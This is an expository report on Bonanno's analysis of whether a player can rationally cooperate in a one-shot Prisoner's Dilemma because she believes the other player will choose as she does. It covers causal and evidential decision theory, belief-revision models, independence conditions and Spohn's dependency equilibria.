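# Bonanno on counterfactuals and rational cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

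## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the belief that the other player will choose as you do

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out a game of this kind at the Rand Corporation in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the familiar story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and tempts each to confess. Much of the writing since then is a search for conditions under which the players would or should cooperate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). One such condition is that the game is repeated, so that a player can reward or punish what the other did in earlier rounds.

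Some philosophers and game theorists have argued that a player may rationally cooperate even in a single round, on the ground that the other player will do whatever she does. The economist Giacomo Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), examines what such a player has to believe and whether she can rationally believe it. He concludes, with reservations, that she can. The belief may be far-fetched, but calling it irrational depends on a further assumption about what a player may believe when she considers acting differently, and Bonanno doubts that rationality requires this assumption.

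Bonanno uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She does better by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Player 2, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating.

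Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same numbers and adds two more arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may bring nothing. Howard ranks dominance as the most powerful of the three arguments, and it also requires the least information, because Player 1 needs to know only her own payoffs, not what Player 2 wants or whether he is rational.

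But the argument depends on her holding Player 2's choice fixed while she varies her own. She compares 3 with 2 in one column and 1 with 0 in the other. A player who thinks Player 2's choice will change with her own has no reason to make either comparison.

Bonanno imagines a Player 1 who believes that Player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bonanno labels her statement COR1, for "correlation"; this report calls what she believes a "matching belief". A matching belief differs from trust. A player who is sure that Player 2 will cooperate whatever she does expects 3 from defecting, so she has every reason to defect. A player with the matching belief doesn't expect 3, because she is convinced that Player 2 will defect if she does.

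### Why anyone would believe it

One reason for the belief is that the game is symmetric. Howard traces the argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 without pressing it hard, and to the philosopher Lawrence Davis, who discussed it in 1977. It assumes, as game theorists usually do, that both players are fully rational, understand the game, and know all this about each other. Player 1 can then reason that Player 2 is very like her and in exactly the same situation, so he will reach the same conclusion she does, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only possible outcomes, and she prefers mutual cooperation.

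Davis returned to the argument in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he tried to show that rationality prescribes cooperation under certain conditions. Bonanno needs only the much weaker claim that a rational player may believe the other player will make the same choice, even if another rational player facing the same payoffs does not.

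Bonanno cites the political scientist Steven Brams, together with Davis, as a defender of the symmetry argument, but Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, also assumes that the prisoners are predictable. In Newcomb's problem, a person faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. Brams shows that the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are a two-sided version of this puzzle. He then assumes that both prisoners are predictable, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. This extra assumption matters because symmetric payoffs alone do not make anyone predictable, since two strangers can look at the same payoff table and choose differently.

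Another ground for this belief is that the players are identical in some relevant respect, as twins might be. Bonanno notes that this is known as the "Identicality Assumption". In the extreme case, Player 2 is a replica of Player 1, so similar to her that the two must act alike. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) credits the twins example to Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. Lewis adds that likeness comes in degrees, so even a poor replica may be some guide to what the original will do, and the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament.

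Lewis also observes that two people may be alike in their irrationality. The symmetry argument requires rationality to lead both players to the same answer. The case of the twins is stronger in one respect, because twins will match even if they share a habit of reasoning badly. These twins are hypothetical, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions experiments in which real twins cooperated more often than strangers did. It adds that nothing suggests they cooperated because of this kind of reasoning.

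### Rational by the player's own lights

Whether a player who believes the other will choose as she does acts rationally depends on what "rational" means. Bonanno begins with a deliberately minimal definition, on which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. This means that there is no other available action that she believes would lead to an outcome she prefers to the one she expects from her choice.

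Bonanno's leading example is the followers of Harold Camping, the president of a Christian radio station in California, who predicted that God would take the elect up into heaven on May 21, 2011. Some followers gave up their jobs, sold their homes and spent large sums spreading the prediction. They believed that the world was about to end and, presumably, that their preaching would help to qualify them for rescue, which they strongly preferred to being left behind. By Bonanno's definition, they acted rationally. Anyone who disagrees must be using a stronger definition of rationality, under which the beliefs themselves can be faulted.

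The matching believer is in the same position. She expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and she prefers 2, so her cooperation is rational by the thin definition. This is a weak standard, since it requires only that her choice fit her beliefs and preferences. Because her choice does fit them, a critic has to show that she ought not to believe the other player will choose as she does.

Economists generally criticize people's beliefs in ways that they do not criticize their preferences. Bonanno cites the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. On the usual view, a person who prefers a drug now to better health later is not irrational. But one can object to a person's belief because she has no evidence for it, has handled the evidence badly, or denies a law of nature. Camping's followers can be criticized at least for lacking evidence. It is harder to say what a player has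 done wrong if she believes the other player will choose as she does, particularly if she is playing against her twin. Bonanno goes on to examine the charge that she violates an independence condition, which requires her to keep the same beliefs about Player 2's choice whichever of her own actions she supposes.

### Two ways to work out the answer

Philosophers already have two theories for cases in which one person's act is evidence about another's without influencing it. According to causal decision theory, a person should judge an action by what it would bring about. According to evidential decision theory, she should judge it by the outcomes to expect on learning that she has taken it. To apply either theory to Bonanno's table using probabilities, one has to treat the payoffs as cardinal, so that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3.

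Take the causal calculation first. Player 1 cannot affect what Player 2 does, so she gives his cooperation some probability *p* and uses the same *p* for both of her options:

- cooperating yields 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- defecting yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating for every value of *p*. A causal decision theorist therefore always defects, without needing to estimate *p*.

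In the evidential calculation Player 1 treats her own choice as a sign of his. Let *r* be the probability that the two choices match. If she cooperates, Player 2 cooperates with probability *r*; if she defects, he cooperates only with probability 1 − *r*. This gives:

- cooperating yields 2*r* + 0(1 − *r*) = 2*r*
- defecting yields 1*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*

Cooperating is better when 2*r* is greater than 3 − 2*r*, that is, when *r* exceeds 0.75. If the match probability is 0.9, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. If it is 0.6, she expects 1.2 and 1.8, so an evidential decision theorist defects as well. The matching belief is the limiting case in which *r* is 1, and she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

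A player's confidence in a match may differ depending on whether she cooperates or defects, so Lewis's formula averages the two figures. In his version, a player who defects collects a thousand dollars, and a player whose partner cooperates receives a million. The evidential theorist cooperates when the average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. With dollars valued at face value, the threshold is 0.5005. Bonanno's table has the same structure. Defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff and the other's cooperation adds 2, so r is one half and the threshold is again 0.75. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma Paradox*, does the calculation with prison terms of one, five and ten years and gets about 0.71.

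Lewis would defect however certain he was that the two players would decide alike. He reasons that the other player will betray him or not regardless of what he does, so defecting gets him an extra thousand in either case. Collins objects to the evidential calculation on similar grounds. He thinks the 0.71 is flawed because it makes one prisoner's decision conditional on the other's, when the two are causally independent. An evidential theorist would reply that a probability can be conditional on an event without that event causing anything. That seems right, but it does not settle which calculation should guide a choice.

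Bonanno's argument does not use any of these thresholds. His payoffs only rank the outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Replacing 3 with 10 in the table keeps the ranking but raises the evidential threshold from 0.75 to about 0.91. Such changes do not affect dominance, which depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. They also do not affect the matching believer's reasoning, because she does not weigh probabilities. She compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and chooses the one she ranks higher.

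Bonanno also treats the preferences behind the payoffs as basic, whereas some economists infer preferences from choices. For Ken Binmore, whom Bonanno quotes, a higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator just records that the player would defect if she knew the other was going to cooperate. Bonanno wants to ask whether a choice fits a player's preferences and beliefs, and it helps to specify the preferences before looking at the choice.

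### States, beliefs and conditionals

Lewis's position shows that the matching belief can be read in two ways. He can be certain that *if he cooperates, the other player will too*, in the sense that learning of his own cooperation would tell him what the other had done. But he denies that *if he were to switch, the other would switch with him*. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, like "If John received my message he will be here soon", and the second is a subjunctive conditional, like "If I were to drop this vase, it would break". Strictly speaking, a counterfactual is a conditional whose "if" clause is false, as when travelers who missed a connection say that they would be home by now if they had caught it. Bonanno notes that this classification is controversial, and that decision theorists tend to use "counterfactual" for any conditional a person relies on in weighing her options.

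To define precisely what a player believes, Bonanno builds a model out of *states*. A state is a full description of one way things could be, including what each player chooses. At each state ω, every player *i* has a *belief set*, written B_i(ω), which contains the states she considers possible there. She believes something if it is true at every state in her belief set. She can be wrong, because the set need not contain the actual state.

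Bonanno illustrates this with a different game, in which the players want to coordinate. Player 1 chooses A or B, and Player 2 chooses between two options, here called left and right. A with left gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 and Player 2 a payoff of 3, B with right gives them 3 and 2, and the other combinations give both nothing. At one state, Player 1 has chosen A and Player 2 has chosen right. Her belief set contains only a state in which he chooses left, and his contains only a state in which she chooses B. Each therefore expects a payoff of 2, but both get nothing.

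Player 1 expects 2 from A at this state, but whether she is rational to choose it also depends on what she thinks would happen if she chose B. Her belief set doesn't include this information, because by a standard assumption a player is never uncertain about her own choice, so she chooses A in every state in the set. If she thinks that Player 2 would still choose left, B would bring her nothing and A is the right choice. If she thinks that he would choose right, B would bring her 3 and A is a mistake. Judging whether a player is rational therefore requires a conditional as well as states and belief sets, which describe only what players do and what they believe about it.

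Bonanno fills this gap with a theory of conditionals developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds at a given state when B is true in the closest states where A is true, meaning those most similar to the given state. A *selection function* takes a state and a supposition and returns these closest states. If the supposition is already true at the given state, the function returns that state alone. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest state, while Lewis allowed for several.

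The theory does not specify which states count as closest. Often they cannot be states in which everything else stays the same. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because his friends are levelheaded and many of them fear heights, so if they all jumped, the most likely explanation is that the bridge was on fire.

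The coordination game raises the same difficulty. In the closest state where Player 1 chooses B instead of A, she might still believe that Player 2 chooses left, but then she expects to get nothing and is no longer rational. Alternatively, she might still be rational, but then she must at least consider it possible that he chooses right, so her beliefs about him have changed. Either her rationality or her beliefs must change along with her action, and the theory of conditionals does not determine which.

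## How Bonanno models the belief, and what earlier game theory assumed

Game theorists had been using models of states and beliefs to judge choices since the 1980s, without any theory of conditionals. To work out what a player thinks would happen if she chose differently, they changed her action and assumed that her beliefs about everyone else stayed the same.

### Holding beliefs fixed

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, included the players' own choices in the description of each state. Each player in his model has some information about which state is the actual one, and always knows her own action. Aumann calls a player "Bayes rational" if her expected payoff, given her information, is at least as high as it would have been had she acted differently. Both payoffs are calculated from the same information, so if she expects Player 2 to cooperate,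 she still expects this when she considers defecting.

Aumann noticed that if a player's information includes her own choice, that choice seems to help her guess what the others will do, which looks odd. He replied that she is really relying on whatever information led her to the choice. Imagining a different action does not change that information, so it gives her no reason to revise her view of the others.

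Aumann's paper is about correlated choices, but it does not support the matching believer. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players watch a coin toss that assigns one of them to defect and the other to cooperate. If they follow it, each gets 3 on average, which is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate knows that the other will defect, so she can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting as well. If the signal assigned both players to cooperate, either could get 6 instead of 2 by defecting alone. A player who ignores her assignment does not change the other's, even though the signal correlates the two.

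Bonanno restates Aumann's definition without probabilities. A choice is "Aumann-rational" unless some other action would give the player a strictly higher payoff at every state in her belief set, holding fixed the other player's choice at each state. Defection dominates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation fails this test whatever the player believes. Even if she is convinced that defecting would leave her worse off, cooperation fails because the test does not depend on that conviction.

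Shin (1992) made the assumption explicit in *Counterfactuals and a theory of equilibrium in games*. He started from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of decisions, which treats a person's act as a fact about the world like any other. As Bonanno explains, a state in Shin's theory specifies a player's beliefs, and she is certain of her own action and assigns probabilities to the actions of the others. Shin then defines a distance between states so that, in the closest state where she acts differently, she assigns the same probabilities to the others' actions as before. His main result is that a player is rational by this measure exactly when she is Aumann-rational, which is unsurprising because Shin's axiom states an assumption already implicit in Aumann's comparison.

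Zambrano (2004) judges a player's choice by the beliefs she would hold in the closest state where she deviates. This agrees with Aumann's approach only if her beliefs about the other player are the same in that state as in the actual one.

### A disposition to revise beliefs

Bonanno adds to the model what each player believes would happen if she acted differently, and lets these beliefs vary from player to player. He calls such a belief a *subjective counterfactual*. His first way of representing it gives each player *i* a selection function, f_i. For a state ω and a supposition E, f_i(ω, E) is the set of states that she would consider possible at ω if she supposed that E was true. E is itself a set of states. For example, the supposition "Player 1 defects" is the set of all states in which Player 1 defects. If E contains every state, supposing it adds no information, so f_i(ω, E) is just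 her belief set B_i(ω). The function therefore gives both her current beliefs and how they would change under a supposition.

The function has to obey certain rules of coherence. They come from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985. According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, it is the most widely accepted account of how a rational agent takes in new beliefs, and its rules are an attempt to capture the idea of changing one's mind as little as possible. In Bonanno's setting they come to this:

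- Whatever she supposes must be true in all the states she then considers possible, and if it is true in any state at all, she must consider at least one possible.
- If the supposition is compatible with her present beliefs, she keeps the states in her belief set where it is true and adds no others.
- If she makes a supposition more specific, and the addition is compatible with what she would already believe under the broader one, she again only discards states.

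If a player is certain that she will cooperate, supposing that she defects contradicts her beliefs, so the rule about compatible suppositions does not apply. She must consider some state where she defects, but these rules don't determine what Player 2 does there.

A theorem Bonanno proved later, in *Rational choice and AGM belief revision* (2009), helps explain why. With finitely many states, a pattern of revision is consistent with the AGM rules exactly when some ranking of the states generates it. The ranking can be read as running from most to least plausible, with the person always moving to the most plausible states in which the supposition is true. The rules require such a ranking to exist but don't specify which one.

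For example, two players might both think mutual cooperation is the most plausible outcome. The first ranks mutual defection next, so when she supposes that she defects, she concludes that her opponent defects too. The second thinks the next most plausible outcome is that she alone defects, so under the same supposition she concludes that her opponent still cooperates. Both players are coherent, so a critic who thinks the first is irrational needs some principle beyond coherence.

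### A model with two states

Bonanno uses this apparatus to restate the matching belief. Player 1 has chosen to cooperate and believes that Player 2 has too. She is happy with her choice because, on the supposition that she defects, she believes he would defect as well. Bonanno labels this statement COR2.

Two states are enough to represent this belief: α, where both players cooperate, and β, where both defect. Player 1 is right about which state she is in, so B_1(α) = {α} and B_1(β) = {β}. She defects only at β, so when she supposes at α that she defects, she considers β, which gives f_1(α, {β}) = {β}. Likewise, when she supposes at β that she cooperates, she considers α. Bonanno leaves out Player 2's beliefs, which do not affect whether Player 1 is rational.

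At α she expects 2 from cooperating. When she supposes that she defects, she considers β, where Player 2 defects and she gets 1. She prefers 2, so her cooperation is rational by the thin definition.

With the same dispositions, Player 1 is irrational at β. She defects there and expects 1, but she also believes that if she cooperated, Player 2 would cooperate and she would get 2. A player who holds the matching belief must therefore cooperate to be rational.

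Aumann's test gives the opposite verdict at both states, as the last row of this table shows.

| | At α | At β |
|---|---|---|
| What both players do | cooperate | defect |
| Player 1's expected payoff from her choice | 2 | 1 |
| From the other action, if she revises her beliefs by f_1 | 1 | 2 |
| From the other action, if she keeps her beliefs about Player 2 | 3 | 0 |

To exclude beliefs like these, one can impose an independence condition. Bonanno calls his first version IND1-subj. Suppose a player considers it possible that her opponent is choosing any of certain actions. Then, whichever action of her own she supposes, she must still consider all of those actions possible for him, and no others. Write [*x*] for the set of states in which player *i* takes action *x*, and σ_j(ω) for what the other player, *j*, does at ω. For two players, the condition is that at every state ω and for every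 action *x*,

{σ_j(ω′) : ω′ ∈ B_i(ω)} = {σ_j(ω′) : ω′ ∈ f_i(ω, [*x*])}

The left side lists what she thinks the other player may be doing, and the right side lists what she thinks he may be doing if she supposes that she takes action *x*. At α the left side contains only cooperation. If *x* is defection, the right side contains only defection, so the condition fails. It also fails at β, with the two actions reversed.

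Changing Player 1's selection function would not repair the model, because from α she can only move to a state in which she defects, and β is the only such state. Satisfying the condition requires adding a state in which she defects while Player 2 cooperates. She would then move there from α, expect a payoff of 3, and have a good reason to defect. A two-state model can represent the matching belief partly because it leaves out that outcome.

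IND1-subj also allows a player's beliefs about how likely the other player's choices are to vary with the choice she supposes she makes, because it restricts only which of those choices she considers possible. The evidential theorist who puts the probability of a match at 0.9 satisfies the condition, since she considers both of Player 2's actions possible whether she supposes that she cooperates or that she defects. At that probability, she cooperates. Shin's axiom would exclude her because it requires the probabilities to stay the same.

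### Beliefs about what an action would cause

Defenders of defection can reply to the two-state model that even if the players will do the same thing, perhaps because they are twins, it is still causally possible for one to defect while the other cooperates. According to causal decision theory, a player therefore has to consider the mismatched outcomes, even if she is sure that they won't occur.

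Bonanno accommodates this view with a second construction, which separates causal facts from beliefs about them. It has one objective selection function, *f*, in place of a personal one for each player. Here f(ω, E) contains the states that would in fact result if E were true at ω. To find what a player believes would happen if E were true, one applies *f* at each state she considers possible and collects the results. If she is wrong about which state she is in, she may also be wrong about what her action would cause.

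Only a player's beliefs matter in judging whether she is rational. Bonanno gives the example of Ann, who needs hot water and faces two taps, one labeled "hot" and the other "cold". She doesn't know that someone has swapped the labels. She would get hot water by turning on the tap labeled "cold", but she is not irrational if she turns on the one labeled "hot".

The same goes for a player whose opponent is secretly a computer. Player 1 thinks she is in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but the computer receives her choice as input and copies it. Cooperating would get her 2 and defecting 1, so cooperating is her best choice. But suppose she believes that Player 2 will defect and would still defect if she cooperated. Then she expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so it is rational for her to defect. The two choices are perfectly correlated, and hers causes the computer's, but this doesn't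 affect whether she is rational because she doesn't know it.

The matching independence condition, IND2-subj, is therefore about what the player believes. Take any state ω′ in her belief set and any action *x* of hers. If ω″ is one of the states that would result at ω′ if she took that action, the other player must do the same thing at both:

if ω′ ∈ B_i(ω) and ω″ ∈ f(ω′, [*x*]), then σ_j(ω″) = σ_j(ω′)

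The player believes that changing her own action would not change the other player's. She can believe this claim when it is false, as the computer's opponent does. Bonanno also constructs a four-state model in which a player disbelieves the claim even though it is true.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | State Player 1 believes she is in | Where her defecting would lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | cooperates | cooperates | β | δ |
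| β | cooperates | cooperates | β | γ |
| γ | defects | defects | γ | γ |
| δ | defects | cooperates | δ | δ |

The players make the same choices at α and β, but if Player 1 defected, Player 2 would still cooperate at α and would defect at β.

The actual state is α, but Player 1 believes it is β. She correctly expects Player 2 to cooperate and herself to get 2. She also believes that defecting would lead to γ, where Player 2 defects and she gets 1. (The preprint places Player 2's defection at β here, but by the model's own definitions it is at γ.) Given these beliefs, she cooperates rationally. In fact, defecting would have led to δ, where Player 2 still cooperates and she gets 3. She is wrong only about what Player 2 would have done if she had defected. His choice is independent of hers, but she believes it isn't, so she passes up the extra payoff.

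Bonanno uses this model to illustrate "causal rationality", a notion Oliver Board introduced in 2006. Board considers each state a player thinks possible, finds the closest state in which she takes some other action, and looks at what her opponents do there. She is causally rational if, judging by those states, she does not expect any other action to give her a higher payoff. Player 1 meets this standard at α, although her cooperation is not Aumann-rational.

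According to Bonanno, Board's main result is that causal rationality coincides with Aumann's notion of rationality if and only if IND2-subj holds. The condition is sufficient because, if a player believes that the others would act the same way whatever she did, moving to the closest state changes only her own action, which is the comparison Aumann makes. Board originally imposed independence as a fact about causes that holds at every state, but acknowledged that the result depends on the players believing in it.

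The result means that a theorist who applies Aumann's definition to the Prisoner's Dilemma and concludes that cooperation is irrational has assumed that the player believes in independence, or has judged her as if she did. Whether a rational player has to believe in independence is a separate question.

### How far the two constructions are equivalent

Bonanno argues that the choice of construction makes no relevant difference for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players choose simultaneously. His argument rests on defining a player's personal function f_i(ω, E) as the set of all states that the causal function *f* yields when applied, under the supposition E, to the states in her belief set B_i(ω). Under this definition, IND2-subj implies IND1-subj.

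The converse does not quite hold. A player might be unsure whether her opponent is cooperating or defecting, and believe that if she changed her action, he would do the opposite of whatever he is now doing. She considers both of his actions possible before and after supposing that she changes her action, so she satisfies IND1-subj. But she violates IND2-subj, because she believes that his action would change if hers did. Bonanno notes that IND1-subj is equivalent to a slightly weaker version of IND2-subj, which compares the whole set of the opponent's possible choices before and after the supposition, without requiring a match at each state.

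His later *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) also connects belief revision with conditionals by combining beliefs with a selection function. A person who revised her beliefs to include φ would believe ψ exactly when she already believes the conditional "if φ were the case, ψ would be the case". Bonanno says that this equivalence does not hold in dynamic games, in which players move in sequence, and that the causal construction may be too restrictive there.

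The definition matters a good deal even for the Prisoner's Dilemma. David Lewis would defect even if he were certain that the other player's choice would match his. If he learned that he was going to cooperate, he would conclude that the other player was too, so a selection function describing how he would respond to such news violates IND1-subj. But Lewis denies that the other player would switch if he did, so his causal beliefs satisfy IND2-subj. Both can hold because his response to the news does not derive from his beliefs about causes, as Bonanno's definition requires it to.

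AGM revision describes learning about a world that stays the same. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* contrasts it with belief *update*, which allows the world itself to change. When Player 1 supposes at α that she defects and moves to β, she may be working out what the news of her defection would tell her about Player 2, or what he would do if she switched. The two-state model fits both readings, but a causal decision theorist could agree that her cooperation is rational only on the second, where she believes that Player 2 would switch if she did.

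## Whether a rational player must treat the other's choice as fixed

Independence is usually required because each player chooses without knowing what the other is doing. Player 2 can't react to a change of mind he never hears about, so if Player 1 thinks he would switch if she did, she seems to assume that her choice can affect his when it can't. Bonanno quotes two statements of this view. The philosopher William Harper wrote in 1988 that causal independence is "part of the idealization built into the normal form", which describes a game as a table of simultaneous choices and payoffs. Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1996 that in such a game one player's choices "cannot influence the beliefs or the actions of the other players".

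Both statements are about influence, whereas an independence condition restricts belief. Getting from one to the other requires the further assumption that a player who knows she can't influence Player 2 must keep the same view of him whatever she supposes about herself. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus write in *Dependency Equilibria*, an undated manuscript, that game theorists have rarely seen a need to justify this step. In general, the step is a fallacy. For example, a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but anyone who sees it fall should expect one.

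The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raises a different objection in his chapter of the 2015 volume that contains Bonanno's. According to the summary in *Book review* (van Basshuysen 2017), he objects that the symmetry argument allows only outcomes in which both players do the same thing, and so replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with another game. In that game the players get either 2 each or 1 each, and neither player is tempted to defect. Bermúdez thinks David Lewis makes the same mistake when he treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a Newcomb problem.

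This is a good objection to anyone who says the mismatched outcomes are impossible. But a player with the matching belief only has to think they won't happen. She can agree that the table gives 3 to a player who defects alone, and that both actions are open to both players. Bonanno's two-state model invites the objection because it leaves out the mismatched outcomes, but his four-state model includes the outcome in which Player 1 defects alone.

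### Correlation without influence

Bonanno answers the case for independence with examples in which someone accepts that two choices are correlated without thinking that either influences the other. One example comes from Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green, who in 1999 added a relation of causal possibility to the usual model of a game. A state is causally possible relative to another if everything that happens in it is consistent with the laws of nature that hold in the other. They suggested that it could be causally necessary for the players to choose alike even though their actions are causally independent. They drew an analogy with the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen phenomenon in quantum mechanics, in which measurements on two distant particles give correlated results although neither measurement seems to affect the other.

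A law like this would give the matching believer more than a correlation. Suppose she asks what would happen if she defected, and considers only states where she defects and the law holds. Player 2 defects in all of them, so she expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, even though she is asking about consequences and not about evidence. But there is no sign of such a law connecting the choices of two people in separate rooms, and Bicchieri and Green allow that their interpretation may be controversial.

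Another, much more ordinary example comes from Robert Aumann's 1987 paper on correlated equilibrium. He imagined a game with three players, two of whom went to business school, perhaps the same one. Player 3 doesn't know what the school teaches and can't guess what Players 1 and 2 will do, but she thinks they will probably act alike. Game theorists widely accept that this belief can be rational, and that Player 3 can hold it without thinking that Players 1 and 2 influence each other. Bonanno asks, in effect, why Player 1 can't also rationally believe that she and Player 2 will probably act alike.

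One answer is that Player 3 can treat Player 1's action as a clue to Player 2's because she is choosing neither. The correlation also depends on her not knowing the curriculum, which the graduates do know. If Player 1 remembers being taught to cooperate, she already expects Player 2 to cooperate, and her own defection would mainly show that she had ignored the lesson.

Bonanno also cites Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, who describe Player 3's belief as an ordinary case of two events with a common cause. But Spohn and colleagues point out that in Brandenburger and Friedenberg's theory, each player considers her own choice independent of everyone else's and sees correlation only among the others' choices. The business-school example therefore supports the claim that one can coherently believe in correlation without influence, but gives little support for using that belief to decide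 what to do oneself.

### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, applies the idea of a common cause to the players' own choices. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he recalls that he first thought of his theory 24 years earlier but put it aside. He doubted that it made sense because it seemed to require a causal loop, with each player's choice depending on the other's. He came to think that the players could believe in a common cause instead. A player's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her action, and two players' states of mind may have a shared history. In the original story, as Spohn and colleagues tell it, the prisoners have committed crimes together for years, long enough to form linked expectations, which they needn't give up when the police separate them.

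A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to each of the four outcomes. It requires that any action a player might take, according to those probabilities, has the highest expected payoff *given that she takes it*. Let p_CD be the probability that Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 defects, and so on for the other outcomes. With Bonanno's payoffs, Player 1 compares

- cooperating: 2p_CC / (p_CC + p_CD)
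- defecting: (3p_DC + p_DD) / (p_DC + p_DD)

This is the evidential calculation, using the same probabilities for both players. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, by contrast, Player 1 keeps the same expectations about Player 2's choice when she considers defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If both players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability zero and the second formula divides zero by zero. Spohn avoids this by approaching certainty gradually. Suppose mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε and mutual defection has probability ε. Cooperating then yields 2(1 − ε)/(1 − ε), which is 2, and defecting yields ε/ε, which is 1. These payoffs stay the same as ε approaches zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Strictly, the 2007 definition requires all four outcomes to have positive probability before the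 limit is reached. Moving probability ε² from mutual cooperation to each mismatched outcome meets this requirement, and the two payoffs still approach 2 and 1.

The result depends on how one approaches certainty. If the ε had been assigned to the outcome in which Player 1 defects alone, defecting would have yielded 3. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable approach exists. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for players who already think that if one of them defected, the other would too, but the definition doesn't require them to think this.

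The game has infinitely many other dependency equilibria, which form two families. This table shows four examples.

| Both cooperate | Only Player 2 defects | Only Player 1 defects | Both defect | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each player thinks the other will match her action with probability 0.75, whether she cooperates or defects. That is the threshold at which an evidential decision theorist is indifferent between the two. The third row is asymmetric because Player 1 sometimes defects against a cooperator and Player 2 never does. Mutual defection, in the last row, also qualifies, so Spohn's theory allows cooperation but doesn't require it.

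Spohn agrees with the conclusion of Lawrence Davis's symmetry argument but finds the argument too quick. Players in the same situation may act alike by all defecting, and Davis doesn't supply a theory of rationality from which cooperation follows. Spohn's theory also applies to games that aren't symmetric. To make cooperation the only rational choice, his theory would need a further rule, such as that players should pick an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for everyone. Spohn and colleagues mention such a rule but leave open how players should choose among equilibria.

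Their manuscript extends the theory to any number of players. They prove that any combination of actions at least as good for everyone as a dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, and that no player can expect less than she could guarantee herself, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To explain where linked expectations might come from, they imagine players who keep a record of actual or imagined rounds. A player who records pairs of choices, not just her opponent's, can see how often he cooperated when she did. If deliberation of the kinds they model converges, it converges to a dependency equilibrium.

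Mathematicians have studied the geometry of these equilibria. Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, state that in every Prisoner's Dilemma, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection, and that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Their proof for mutual cooperation doesn't work as printed, because its sequence gives Player 2 the highest payoff for defecting, but the ε construction above works for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, use a somewhat different definition for cases where some action has probability zero, which also admits the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Spohn's definition excludes these because the cooperator gets less than she could guarantee herself. Portakal and Windisch also describe the players'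 actions as influencing each other in a causal loop, which is the interpretation Spohn rejects.

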